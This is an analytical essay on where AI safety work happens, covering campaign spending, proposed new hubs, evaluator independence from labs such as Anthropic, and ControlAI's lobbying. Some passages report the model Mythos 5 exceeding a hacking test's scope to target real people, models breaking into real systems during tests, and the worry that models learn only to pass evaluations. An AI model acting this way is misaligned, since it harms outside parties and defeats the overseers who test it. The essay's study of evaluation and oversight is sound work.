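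Public First Action, a non-profit that favours stronger safeguards, leads the other side. It doesn't have to name its donors, but Anthropic has disclosed its own gifts. Anthropic gave its first $20 million on the condition that the group use it to educate the public about AI policy and not for political purposes, according to an article on Representative Lieu's office website. The group had raised $80 million by the end of June, including money from employees at OpenAI and Google, according to the same article. That is eight times the annual budget of the federal testing centre.

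Figures for how much Leading the Future has raised vary. In February it announced that it had raised more than $125 million, but in June an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026) put the total at more than $75 million. The higher figure may include pledges or money held by an affiliated non-profit. The main committee still had $31.5 million at the end of June, after giving $10 million to each of two affiliates (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026)).

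By late June, groups favouring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million from groups favouring lighter regulation, out of more than $50 million of AI-related spending counted by Fortune (2026). The balance varied by state. In Texas, The Texas Tribune (2026) found that American Mission, part of Leading the Future's network, accounted for more than three-quarters of AI-related PAC spending on congressional races through mid-March.

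Fortune looked at 35 elections and concluded that AI companies had gotten very little in return for their spending by the summer. The two sides had fought over the same seat only once, in the Manhattan primary where Bores was a candidate. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) judged that candidates who wanted safety rules were "far from silenced" by that day's primaries. But spending can also work by frightening politicians who are never targeted, which a count of wins and losses would miss.

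A campaign donor doesn't need to live in Washington to do any of this, since the voters are elsewhere and much of the money comes from California. But it makes work harder for researchers there who need both parties to listen to them. Both networks have separate committees for Democrats and Republicans, but by mid-2026 Leading the Future's committees had spent $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans, according to the tracker Citation Needed. If AI safety comes to look like a Democratic cause, Republicans will be less willing to listen to researchers at a nonpartisan think tank, whatever their papers recommend.

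## The case for more cities

Many AI safety jobs require people to live near Berkeley, London or Washington, or favour those who do. Critics think this shuts out good candidates and leaves the field too dependent on one social circle. They also think other cities would be cheaper and would reach more people. In 2026 supporters of new hubs named Seattle, Los Angeles, Dallas, Austin, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal as cities with many technology workers but no AI safety hub.

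Each proposed hub would begin as a shared office with somebody to run it. New organisations, independent researchers and people working remotely for employers elsewhere would rent or borrow desks, and local groups would use the space for events. At least at first, a hub in Denver would serve only people who already live there.

### People who cannot move

A recent graduate can go to Berkeley for a summer and stay if it works out, but a 40-year-old lawyer with a working partner and children at school usually can't, however worried she is about AI. Supporters argue that a local office would let her meet people in the field before she resigns, and might give her somewhere to work afterwards. They say it would also offer her advice, and perhaps a co-founder, if she wanted to start an organisation.

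Interviews with people like her suggest that moving is only one of the obstacles. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on conversations with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 people who lead organisations or recruit for them. The professionals had worked for 15 years on average, and at least three had left well-paid jobs while supporting families. Much of their trouble came from how organisations hire. One candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Recruiters struggled to judge experience from other fields, and some screened for attendance at the community's events or fluency in its vocabulary. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Geography came up mainly because some employers hold in-person work tests lasting several days, which require travel, time off and sometimes a visa.

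An office in Denver could help the lawyer learn the field's vocabulary and meet people who would vouch for her, but it would not shorten an eight-month hiring process, and there would still be one post for 670 applicants. The interviews may understate the problem of distance. Most of the professionals came forward after an earlier article on the same subject, and someone who had ruled out the field because she couldn't move would have had little reason to do so.

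*There should be more AI safety orgs*, written by a founder, attributed unused talent to a shortage of employers, because existing organisations could not grow fast enough to absorb it. On this view, a new hub helps if it produces organisations that hire people or if its members can work for employers elsewhere. Kairos, for example, which runs programmes to bring people into AI safety, has advertised remote jobs with optional desks in Berkeley, London or Cambridge, Massachusetts. A city where a dozen people already have jobs like these is a much better candidate for an office than one that only has many programmers.

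### A narrow social circle

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes funders and researchers who work in the same few buildings and are often each other's friends, housemates or partners. Transformer, a publication about AI, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, so it partly belongs to the circle it criticises. The article's main concern is that a few ideas can dominate research without enough scrutiny. Dan Hendrycks, who directs a safety non-profit in San Francisco, called the surge of interest in one kind of interpretability research "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Redwood's detour into interpretability, which its leaders now regret, partly fits this account.

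The same closeness saves time in hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that taking on someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger. This is an advantage in a fast-moving field, but it also leads employers to overlook people like the lawyer in Denver.

A writer using the name "Mr. Counsel" makes the political version of the argument in *AI Safety's Berkeley Bubble and the Allies We're Not Even Trying to Recruit*. He shares the community's fears about AI but thinks its most influential members are too alike: fairly young, highly educated, very online, and overwhelmingly on the left in American politics. He says they rarely meet the judges, regulators, politicians and financiers who could do something about AI, and that they would lose friends by treating a conservative as an equal.

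His main evidence is the online discussion of MIRI's plan to leave Berkeley. By his count, people wrote 160 comments about topics such as quiet, walks, ticks and whether a town was friendly to gay and transgender people, and almost nobody asked what kinds of people they would never meet there. He calls Bellingham "basically Berkeley Jr." and concludes that MIRI was looking for comfort.

Counsel's complaint is only partly fair. MIRI left political variety off its list of criteria, but its other favourite site, which Counsel doesn't mention, was within easy reach of New York, and one commenter brought up access to power. MIRI also wanted a place to do research, and quiet is a sensible requirement for that. The complaint applies better to the advocacy MIRI took up later.

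He proposes a different pitch for people the community has neglected. Classical liberals, who favour free markets and distrust concentrated power, and conservatives who care about the rule of law have long opposed rulers who answer to nobody. He would tell them that advanced AI could become such a ruler, a central planner above voters, courts and markets. He thinks Yudkowsky wasted a chance to make this case when he gave his usual talk on EconTalk, an economics podcast with many such listeners. He wants somebody to be explicitly responsible for building these alliances, though he does not ask everyone to leave Berkeley.

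*Making a conservative case for alignment* describes a similar effort, in which visitors new to policy spoke with members of the House AI task force, senior congressional staff and think-tank researchers on the Republican side. The visitors found "significant receptivity" to the risks when they approached as "authentically in-group". This is their own impression of friendly meetings, not evidence of how anyone voted. But it supports Counsel's view that belonging matters, since a visitor from Berkeley would struggle to seem like part of the group.

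One objection to courting conservatives is that it could make AI safety partisan. In *We need to morally stigmatize anyone associated with building AGI/ASI*, a speaker who had courted them answers that the aim is to find arguments that work about equally well on each side. He had talked to conservatives about the dignity of work and the sanctity of marriage, and would raise economic inequality with liberals. Another participant in these debates doubted that Republicans would be reliable allies, because so many follow President Trump and would change their minds if he did. Senator Budd's letter to the White House defending CAISI is a small counterexample.

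Counsel is probably right that the community is missing allies, but opening new hubs is an odd way to find them. Most of the people he wants to reach are in Washington or can be reached through a podcast. Seattle is about as left-wing as Berkeley. An office in Dallas would have to recruit locally to bring in more conservatives, since researchers who moved there from California would add hardly any.

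### Cost and reach

The best-known argument for leaving the Bay Area on practical grounds dates from 2022, when an effective altruist proposed centring the American movement between Boston and Washington. The East Coast had many more leading universities to recruit from. Flights to London took 8 hours from New York and 11 from San Francisco. Boston and Washington were cheaper than the Bay Area, though New York was not, and better public transport would save people money on taxis. The proposal also noted that critics liked to portray the movement as the pet project of Silicon Valley billionaires.

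All this concerned effective altruism as a whole, including its work on pandemics and animal welfare. The proposal conceded that people already in the Bay Area, especially those focused on AI safety, might do best to stay. One commenter pointed out that anyone serious about saving money would leave cities altogether. Another thought a hub should be small enough for any two members to meet every week, which Boston, New York and Washington are too large for. He liked Boston because it had less of a status hierarchy than Berkeley, but he expected one to develop if Boston ever became as important.

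Since then, the East Coast has acquired much of what the proposal called for. Boston has several university research groups and a shared office in nearby Cambridge, and Washington has a policy community. But the Bay Area has gained more, because OpenAI and Anthropic have become far larger and their shareholders may soon be major donors. The case for making the East Coast the main centre of AI safety is therefore weaker than in 2022, though the case for an office in Boston is stronger.

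It is also unclear whether donors or employees would benefit from the savings in cheaper cities. Kairos advertised one of its remote posts with a single salary range of $90,000 to $150,000. Unless employers pay people less in cheaper cities, lower rents will benefit employees without saving donors any money.

By 2022, many effective altruists had moved temporarily to the Bahamas, home of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major donor to the movement. *Where would we set up the next EA hubs?* took this as evidence that plenty of people will relocate "as long as the outcome justifies it", but doubted that the islands suited a permanent hub. FTX collapsed that November, and a new city that depends on one donor is vulnerable in the same way.

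The argument from reach is stronger outside North America, because many people there cannot get a visa for the United States or Britain. CalEA's *AI Safety Hub Free Agency* (August 2026) proposes sending experienced founders to cities without a hub. Each founder would spend three to six months in a city, following a written playbook and finding a local person to own the project, then keep advising from abroad. The candidates include Seoul, because South Korea makes many of the memory chips that AI needs; Kyiv, because of the military use of AI in Ukraine; and Jakarta, because it is the capital of the world's fourth most populous country and has only a chat group. The plan is plausible, since outsiders have already started hubs in Singapore and Lisbon.

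A commenter replied that founding a hub takes local knowledge and contacts, and that veteran organisers could advise without moving. Volunteers in Bulgaria started with online courses in 2024 and began building a group in Sofia by mid-2025, once they knew that people were interested. If nobody had signed up for the courses, they would have lost some evenings but avoided paying a year's rent.

The most distinctive gap may be in China. *Dorms for AI safety*, whose author lives between London and Beijing, names several safety organisations in China but says people aren't flocking to them as they do to Berkeley. An office in Austin will not influence China's AI companies or its government. For political reasons, though, American donors and founders are badly placed to build a hub there.

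### The case for concentration

Every benefit of Berkeley described earlier, from chance meetings to easy job changes, depends on many people living in one place. A hub in Denver would help the lawyer who can't leave. But it might also persuade a 25-year-old who would have learned more in Berkeley to stay in Denver, and it would make Berkeley slightly less useful to everyone else.

Even short distances can matter a lot. Mox, already in San Francisco, has considered moving or opening a second site because its building is not within walking distance of many AI labs. METR was considering offices in the financial district to be very close to the labs. An office in Seattle would poorly serve groups that work with the labs every week. But a philosopher or a specialist in export controls gains much less from being near Anthropic.

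People who can run a hub are also scarce. In the same planning notes, Mox asked who would be good at leading AI safety in San Francisco. If the answer isn't obvious in the field's biggest hub, finding someone in Atlanta will be harder. Money alone does not solve this. Kairos raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work and was then recruiting for ten roles at once. Someone who could fill one of those roles could probably also run a hub, and supporters of new hubs accept that such people have many other good uses for their time.

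This is a strong objection to sending a proven founder to Jakarta for six months, but a much weaker one to backing a capable organiser who lives in Denver and will not leave, since she would not have joined either Mox or one of Kairos's in-person programmes anyway. Donors should therefore look for a capable organiser before they choose a city.

New hubs could also end up sending people to the old ones. Under the August 2026 plan, it would count as a success if at least five people from each new city got into further fellowships or AI safety jobs, and some local leaders are expected to leave for London or San Francisco. This would be good for the field as a whole but would not help the people who cannot move, who were the main reason for opening the office.

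### Organisations that work in two cities

Some organisations use the existing hubs for different tasks, so their staff don't have to choose between them. GovAI, for example, is based in Britain but has run its summer fellowship in Washington. Such organisations have to maintain a second set of desks, supervisors and contacts, and the five-hour time difference leaves only a few shared working hours a day.

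The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* meets in different places at different stages. Fellows work part-time from 30 September 2026 to 28 February 2027, each on one policy idea. They were due to meet in California for four days in November to get advice from mentors and get to know each other. In late February they are to gather in Washington to launch their policy memos and meet people who might act on them. Between the two gatherings they attend training sessions and reading groups.

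Fellows receive $5,000, about a quarter of GovAI's stipend for a summer in Washington. But they can keep their jobs and homes, so this programme suits the mid-career lawyer better than any existing hub. She does give up daily contact. She can present a memo during a few days in Washington, but she can't get to know congressional staff well in that time.

Another option is to hire someone who already knows the other city. In June 2026, Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety set up a Frontier Security Institute to connect AI developers with the national security agencies, according to *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026). It put a 23-year Navy veteran who had advised the Secretary of Defense in charge. He already has contacts that a researcher from San Francisco would need years to make.

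Kairos has gone furthest in working without a central base. Staff work from home or from a hub, and Kairos pays their office costs either way. It brings the whole team together three times a year and expects staff to travel to conferences and events three to six times a year. That much travel may be hard for parents of small children, though it is easier than moving to California.

### How to tell whether a fourth hub helps

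Nobody has yet measured what a new hub adds. A count of its members would prove little, because some of them would have found work in AI safety anyway. Field-building in general has this weakness. A 2026 audit of 17 AI safety talent programmes found that none had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who did not take part.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is a starting point. It profiles more than 600 people who took part in nine fellowships, including those of MATS, GovAI and IAPS. On a preliminary count, about 80% were still working in AI safety. Adding where each person lived before and after their fellowship would show how many had moved to a hub and how the others were doing. The data would still leave out people who never applied because they couldn't move.

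BlueDot keeps a list, by city, of people who have said they want to work on AI safety, which could help measure a hub's effect. Before a hub opens in Seattle, a researcher could take the names for Seattle and for a similar city without a hub, such as Denver, and check two years later how many people on each list were doing safety work without having moved. If donors planned to open several hubs, they could choose the order by lot and use the cities still waiting as the comparison. With so few cities the result would be rough, so only a large difference, such as a threefold one, would be convincing.

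The researcher should also ask where the hub's members came from and what its founder would otherwise have done. If half the desks in Seattle went to people who had left Berkeley, the hub would mostly have moved existing researchers around. Donors would have a good reason to pay for a fifth hub if those desks went instead to Microsoft and Amazon engineers who had lived in Seattle for ten years and had no way into the field before.

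## Does closeness to AI companies help safety research or bias it?

A researcher who wants to know what an unreleased model can do, or how a company trained it, has to get the answer from the company. People who favour the Bay Area think researchers get such answers through personal contact, because lab staff share drafts, data and computing power with people they trust. Critics think that someone who depends on a lab's goodwill will keep quiet about its failings, study what the lab wants studied, and probably end up working there. Both could be right, so the disagreement is over whether the knowledge is worth the loss of candour.

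The answer depends partly on the type of work. When Redwood publishes a technique for controlling AI systems, anyone can try it, regardless of Redwood's ties to AI companies. But an evaluator who has read a company's confidential data and reports that its models are safe is asking the public to trust her judgment, and even a small bias could do a lot of harm.

The answer also depends on what "close" means. Physical proximity, formal access agreements, and financial or personal ties often go together in Berkeley, but a group can have one without the others. AISI tests American models from London under agreements with the companies, and a lab employee can donate to a group on another continent. Friendships and shared offices depend much more on the city, so they are the main ties a researcher gains or loses by moving.

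### AISI's San Francisco office

AISI had agreements with the labs but also wanted staff near them. In May 2024 the British government announced that the institute would open its first overseas office in San Francisco that summer, with a research director leading a new technical team. AISI said the office would help it hire, work closely with its American counterpart and engage with other researchers. Electronic Specifier's *UK Government opens AI Safety Institute in San Francisco* also lists contact with the big labs in London and San Francisco as a reason, and Landi (2024), in *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco office*, reported that AISI wanted closer ties with Silicon Valley.

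Hiring is the most convincing of these reasons. An engineer with a partner and a house in Oakland could test models for the British government without moving abroad. The American counterpart is a weaker reason than it used to be because it has become so unstable.

AISI's access to models seems to have improved after the announcement. UK AISI's *Our fourth progress report*, published at the same time, gave results from tests of publicly available models. Since then, AISI has tested GPT-5 and Mythos when the public could not use them. The office may have helped, but AISI also hired many more experts in those years, which would have made companies keener to work with it wherever it was based.

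Anyone who wanted to influence the White House's decision to interrupt AISI's testing in September 2026 needed contacts in Washington, and a local office could not have prevented the interruption.

AISI also caught Mythos 5 targeting real people during a hacking test without working from Anthropic's offices. The model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its standard practice at the time, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. For this kind of work, an evaluator mainly needs access to the model and the company's permission to test it.

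### METR inside Anthropic

An evaluator needs internal records, and people who can explain them, to learn how well a company monitors its model or how quickly the next one is coming. She can't learn either by testing the model. METR's dealings with Anthropic in 2026 show what an outside group gains as its access grows.

METR tested Mythos 5 in June with little inside information. It ran 38 of its hardest software tasks over the internet, which a team in any city could have done, and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). It thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

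METR had more information in October. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the company's internal account of the risks from its models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

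Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. After hearing its comments, Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes and kept their conclusions. This is good evidence against the claim that access to a company always silences researchers. But a veto can still make researchers more cautious in their first draft, and outsiders can't tell when that has happened.

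The next assessment went deeper. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews with employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

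This access let METR correct a public claim by Anthropic. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that in August the company had said AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In its confidential report, the company gave a central estimate just under two and conceded that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR also learned when most of Anthropic's staff had gained access to unreleased models, which nobody could have worked out from product launches.

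In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. The explanation is reasonable, since people worried about an AI race should not want to help competitors move faster. But the redactions mean the public has to rely most on METR's judgment where METR's access was most useful.

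METR could still publish unwelcome conclusions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out the same day, agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues against any reliance on private reviews at this stage. She says that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that a company's training may have taught its models only to do well on the tests. An accountant, by contrast, can check private books because everyone already agrees on how to add them up. If Cotra is right, even an honest evaluator inside a lab is a poor substitute for publishing the evidence, because other researchers need to argue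 over the evidence before the field can agree on standards.

METR's involvement had one benefit that did not depend on METR's judgment. In July, Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models broke into real systems during tests. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it noticed some transcripts it had missed and found another break-in. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A company may check its own records more carefully when it knows an outsider will read them, and that outsider could just as well be based in London.

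More recent arrangements do require people to work on site. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has brought six METR employees into its offices and given them equipment and internal tools, while keeping the right to require some redactions. Living in the Bay Area makes such a posting easier, but a British team could come for three months. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that its early-2026 pilot also included Google, Meta and OpenAI, so a team based in the area could work on several companies without moving again.

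### Friends, funders and free tokens

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) thinks METR is far too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works at Constellation, which also hosts lab staff. Gyges says an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

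Gyges also objects to METR's funding. METR takes no cash from labs but accepts free tokens, the units in which companies sell use of their models, and Gyges thinks these are worth millions of dollars. Coefficient Giving's main donors have invested in Anthropic, and its former head, Holden Karnofsky, now works there and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR grew out of an organisation that Open Philanthropy had funded, and it later received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects this money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

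Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its autumn reviews. Those reviews contained serious criticism, so METR's ties had not silenced it. But METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, and the redactions make it hard to tell whether a reviewer without those ties would have agreed. METR would look more independent if it moved out of Constellation, and more so if it moved to Chicago, where its staff would meet fewer lab employees at parties. But it could still receive free tokens and keep the same funders there. Anthropic could also still end METR's access at any time, which Gyges considers a basic difference between METR and a bank regulator.

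Shares in AI companies create a similar problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own equity in a company they evaluate. They may still receive donations from people who do. The evaluation group Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and another 6% from those of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. These donations were all unrestricted, and Transluce refuses any money that would give a funder editorial control. The donors therefore can't order it to change a finding, but they can stop giving, and few non-profits could easily absorb the loss of 38% of their revenue. Anthropic's stock market listing may put more groups in this position, in any city.

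Disclosure like Transluce's helps readers judge the risk of bias but does not remove it. Even ties that have no effect on the research can damage its reputation. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some outside evaluators have been attacked for being close to effective altruism. AISI has an advantage here because taxpayers fund it, although it relies on the companies' cooperation.

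People who change jobs bring knowledge and loyalties with them. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that governments will not find the political will to restrain AI while "the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies". Benton probably knows which questions to ask Anthropic better than almost anyone METR could have hired from outside the company. But his manager at Anthropic was Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, so METR would be wise to have somebody else judge Hubinger's work.

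### Leaving the labs

The autumn resignations offer some evidence about whether lab employees can speak freely. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly (Revkin, 2026, *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*). He was not a safety researcher, but he had seen how both companies made decisions. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but felt trapped in a race.

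Two senior safety researchers who still worked at Anthropic publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who has praised the conversations at Constellation, wrote that senior employees were more worried than junior ones. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) also mentions a July letter in which more than 1,300 staff at frontier labs called for tools to slow the automation of AI development.

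So working for a lab does not stop people from saying that AI is dangerous, but it may make it harder for them to criticise a particular launch or a manager's decision. David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). When he resigned in October, he criticised the company's culture in The Atlantic, arguing that its practice of releasing products and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures were growing as the models became more capable.

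Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) also relays a report that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The dismissals had no reported connection to Robinson's departure, and most companies would dismiss someone for a serious leak. Still, a researcher who learns something alarming at a lab may have to choose between telling the public and keeping her job.

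In response to Robinson, OpenAI said that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Both companies also made a real concession by pausing some training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. According to Nolan, executives at both companies deny that safety and capability inherently conflict, because more powerful models usually seem better at doing what users intend. But this argument does not address Robinson's complaint about how OpenAI behaves between launches.

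In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with releasing the next model. He also quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as they can. This points to a bias that no veto or redaction would reveal, in which people talk openly about the danger but stop considering whether to quit.

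Bengio stands to gain from his appeal because he is recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal to build safer AI. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work, so some researchers can leave a lab, and the Bay Area, without giving up well-funded technical research.

He acknowledges that lab employees have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. This is the main reason to stay. Benton adds that some of his former colleagues fear that less conscientious people would take over if their companies stopped. That may be true, though it is also a convenient belief for someone with a high salary. Hubinger's warning carried weight in September because he was still at Anthropic, and if everyone like him left, the public would have fewer informed witnesses. Bengio's argument is strongest for people whose work mainly makes the next model easier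 to sell. Someone who can change how a company monitors its models, or tell METR which records to ask for, has a much stronger reason to stay.

### How to measure the bias

Most of this evidence is testimony or single cases, and much of it concerns Anthropic in 2026. For a fair comparison, evaluators in different places would need the same material. Anthropic could send its next confidential risk report to METR, to AISI and to a team with no friends or funders in the field, perhaps experts hired by an accounting firm. Each team would write down its conclusions before talking to the others. A neutral reader could then compare how many problems each team found and how severely it judged them.

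AISI and Anthropic came close to this on 23 October 2026, when each published an investigation of the Mythos 5 incident. But AISI recreated the test in simulation while Anthropic examined the original transcripts, so any difference between their findings could be due to their different methods.

The teams should also deposit their first drafts with someone the company does not control. Once the commercial secrets were no longer sensitive, comparing the drafts with the published versions would show what the company had changed. The comparison would not show whether the teams had softened the first drafts themselves. To test for that, the company would have to give up its veto over some randomly chosen reviews and see whether those were harsher.

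The value of being nearby is easier to test. METR could interview half of a group of lab staff in person and the other half by video, chosen at random, and count how often each format revealed a document or problem METR had not known about. Fifteen interviews would be too few, but a year's worth at several companies might be enough. If video worked as well, an evaluator in London with a good access agreement would have little reason to move. If in-person interviews revealed far more, AISI should send some of its London staff to San Francisco for a few months at a time.

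## Does access to government change policy?

Usually only a government can make a company act when an evaluator finds that its model is dangerous. Safety advocates therefore brief lawmakers, take placements in their offices and work inside a government testing institute. Supporters of working in London and Washington expect this access to lead eventually to binding rules. Sceptics think officials can listen for years and will act only when a scandal or an accident forces them to.

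People who think access changes policy also disagree about where to seek it. British politicians are easier to reach, but most of the leading companies are American. If a US federal law would reduce the danger ten times as much as a British one, London is the better choice only for an advocate who is more than ten times as likely to succeed there. Nobody has measured either ratio, but one campaign group has tried much the same method in both countries.

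### ControlAI in two countries

ControlAI, a non-profit, wants governments to ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". Its staff write to lawmakers they have never met, ask for a meeting, explain bluntly that such a system could kill everyone, and ask for their public support. They began in Britain in late 2024 and in the United States in mid-2025.

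Early in the British campaign, about 60 meetings had produced 20 signatures, or one in three. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, co-written by lgonza, 125 politicians had signed and more than 160 meetings had taken place by 5 May 2026. Of the signatories, 93 sat in the Westminster Parliament and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. Dividing signatures by meetings would overstate the success rate, because many people signed by email or before their meeting began. Among politicians who had not yet signed when their meeting began, 48.5% did so afterwards.

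The rate has risen from a third to almost half. The pitch may have improved, or later recruits may have felt safer signing once a former AI minister had. The analysis is friendly to ControlAI: members of Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, wrote it, and ControlAI commented on a draft. Anyone can check the signatures, since supporters agree to have their names published, but the 48.5% figure depends on ControlAI's private records of its meetings.

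The table uses lgonza's figures for the period up to May 2026. The last column divides the meetings by the staff time spent.

| Country | Staff | Months | Meetings | Per staff member per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | about 3 | 16 | 160+ with politicians | 3.3 |
| Canada | 1 | 9 | 100 lawmakers | 11 |
| United States | about 1.2 | 9 | 18 members of Congress; staff in 90+ offices | 1.7 members; 8 offices |

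A ControlAI employee in Britain met about twice as many politicians a month as one in the United States. The true gap may be wider, because the British team also spent time on debates and legislation. Congressional staff were much easier to meet than members of Congress, as Green-Lowe also found.

The comparison shows that British politicians are easier to meet, but not that they are easier to persuade, because ControlAI publishes no American success rate. Its page about the United States reports more than 100 briefings of members of Congress and staff, and more than 195,000 messages from constituents, but no signatures. ControlAI also asks for different things in the two countries. British politicians sign a statement that calls superintelligence a threat to national and global security and asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. In Washington,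 ControlAI argues for a worldwide ban. Even if it published an American rate, a lower one might only mean that a ban is harder to support.

### What the signatures led to

In its 2025 impact report, ControlAI (2026) credits the campaign with two legislative proposals, which ControlAI helped write, and two debates in the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected upper chamber.

The first was an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed it in March 2026 with 11 co-sponsors from three parties. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one likely to disable critical infrastructure on a large scale. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it could also become the first law to define superintelligence. The House of Commons had not considered the amendment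 by early May. On 30 November the government promised to pass the bill and announced its own amendment, but that was about whether the new cyber rules should cover government services.

Sobel's second proposal, in September, was much more ambitious. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit the development of superintelligence in Britain, restrict the work leading up to it and commit the country to seeking an international agreement. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, without government sponsorship. Such bills rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The government declined to support the bill, though Figueiredo (2026) reported that the government remained open to narrower national security measures.

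More than 70 MPs and peers then asked Burnham to back the ban, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. That is fewer than the 93 at Westminster who had signed ControlAI's statement by May, so some signatories were apparently not ready to go further. A signature is still useful, because a peer can approach colleagues who would ignore a stranger's email. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, describes Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the Lords, as leading the campaign in Parliament.

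Without ControlAI, Parliament would probably not have seen either text, but neither has changed the law. One reason is that the group mostly meets backbenchers (politicians without a government post), while ministers control most of Parliament's time. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, and about one involving ControlAI. Ministers are supposed to meet companies, so these counts don't prove undue influence, but they do suggest that 125 signatures are a poor guide to what the government hears.

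ControlAI briefed the Prime Minister's office, and its *Campaign Statement* says it presented a full draft bill there. The briefing took place by May 2026, while Keir Starmer was still Prime Minister. Burnham replaced him two months later, and any goodwill ControlAI had built with Starmer's advisers lost most of its value.

### The letter to Burnham

AISI's staff have the access that ControlAI lacks, because they work for the government. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), AISI's directors briefed Burnham on 29 November 2026 about the growing risks. They said that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of AI improving itself without people had come much closer in recent months. They were "highly uncertain", but believed that on the current course AI could outpace people's ability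 to control it. They also wrote that existing safety methods have "significant limitations", and that there is no reliable evidence these methods will be adequate for much more capable systems.

Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He said humans must always keep control of AI. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked AISI to publish the letter.

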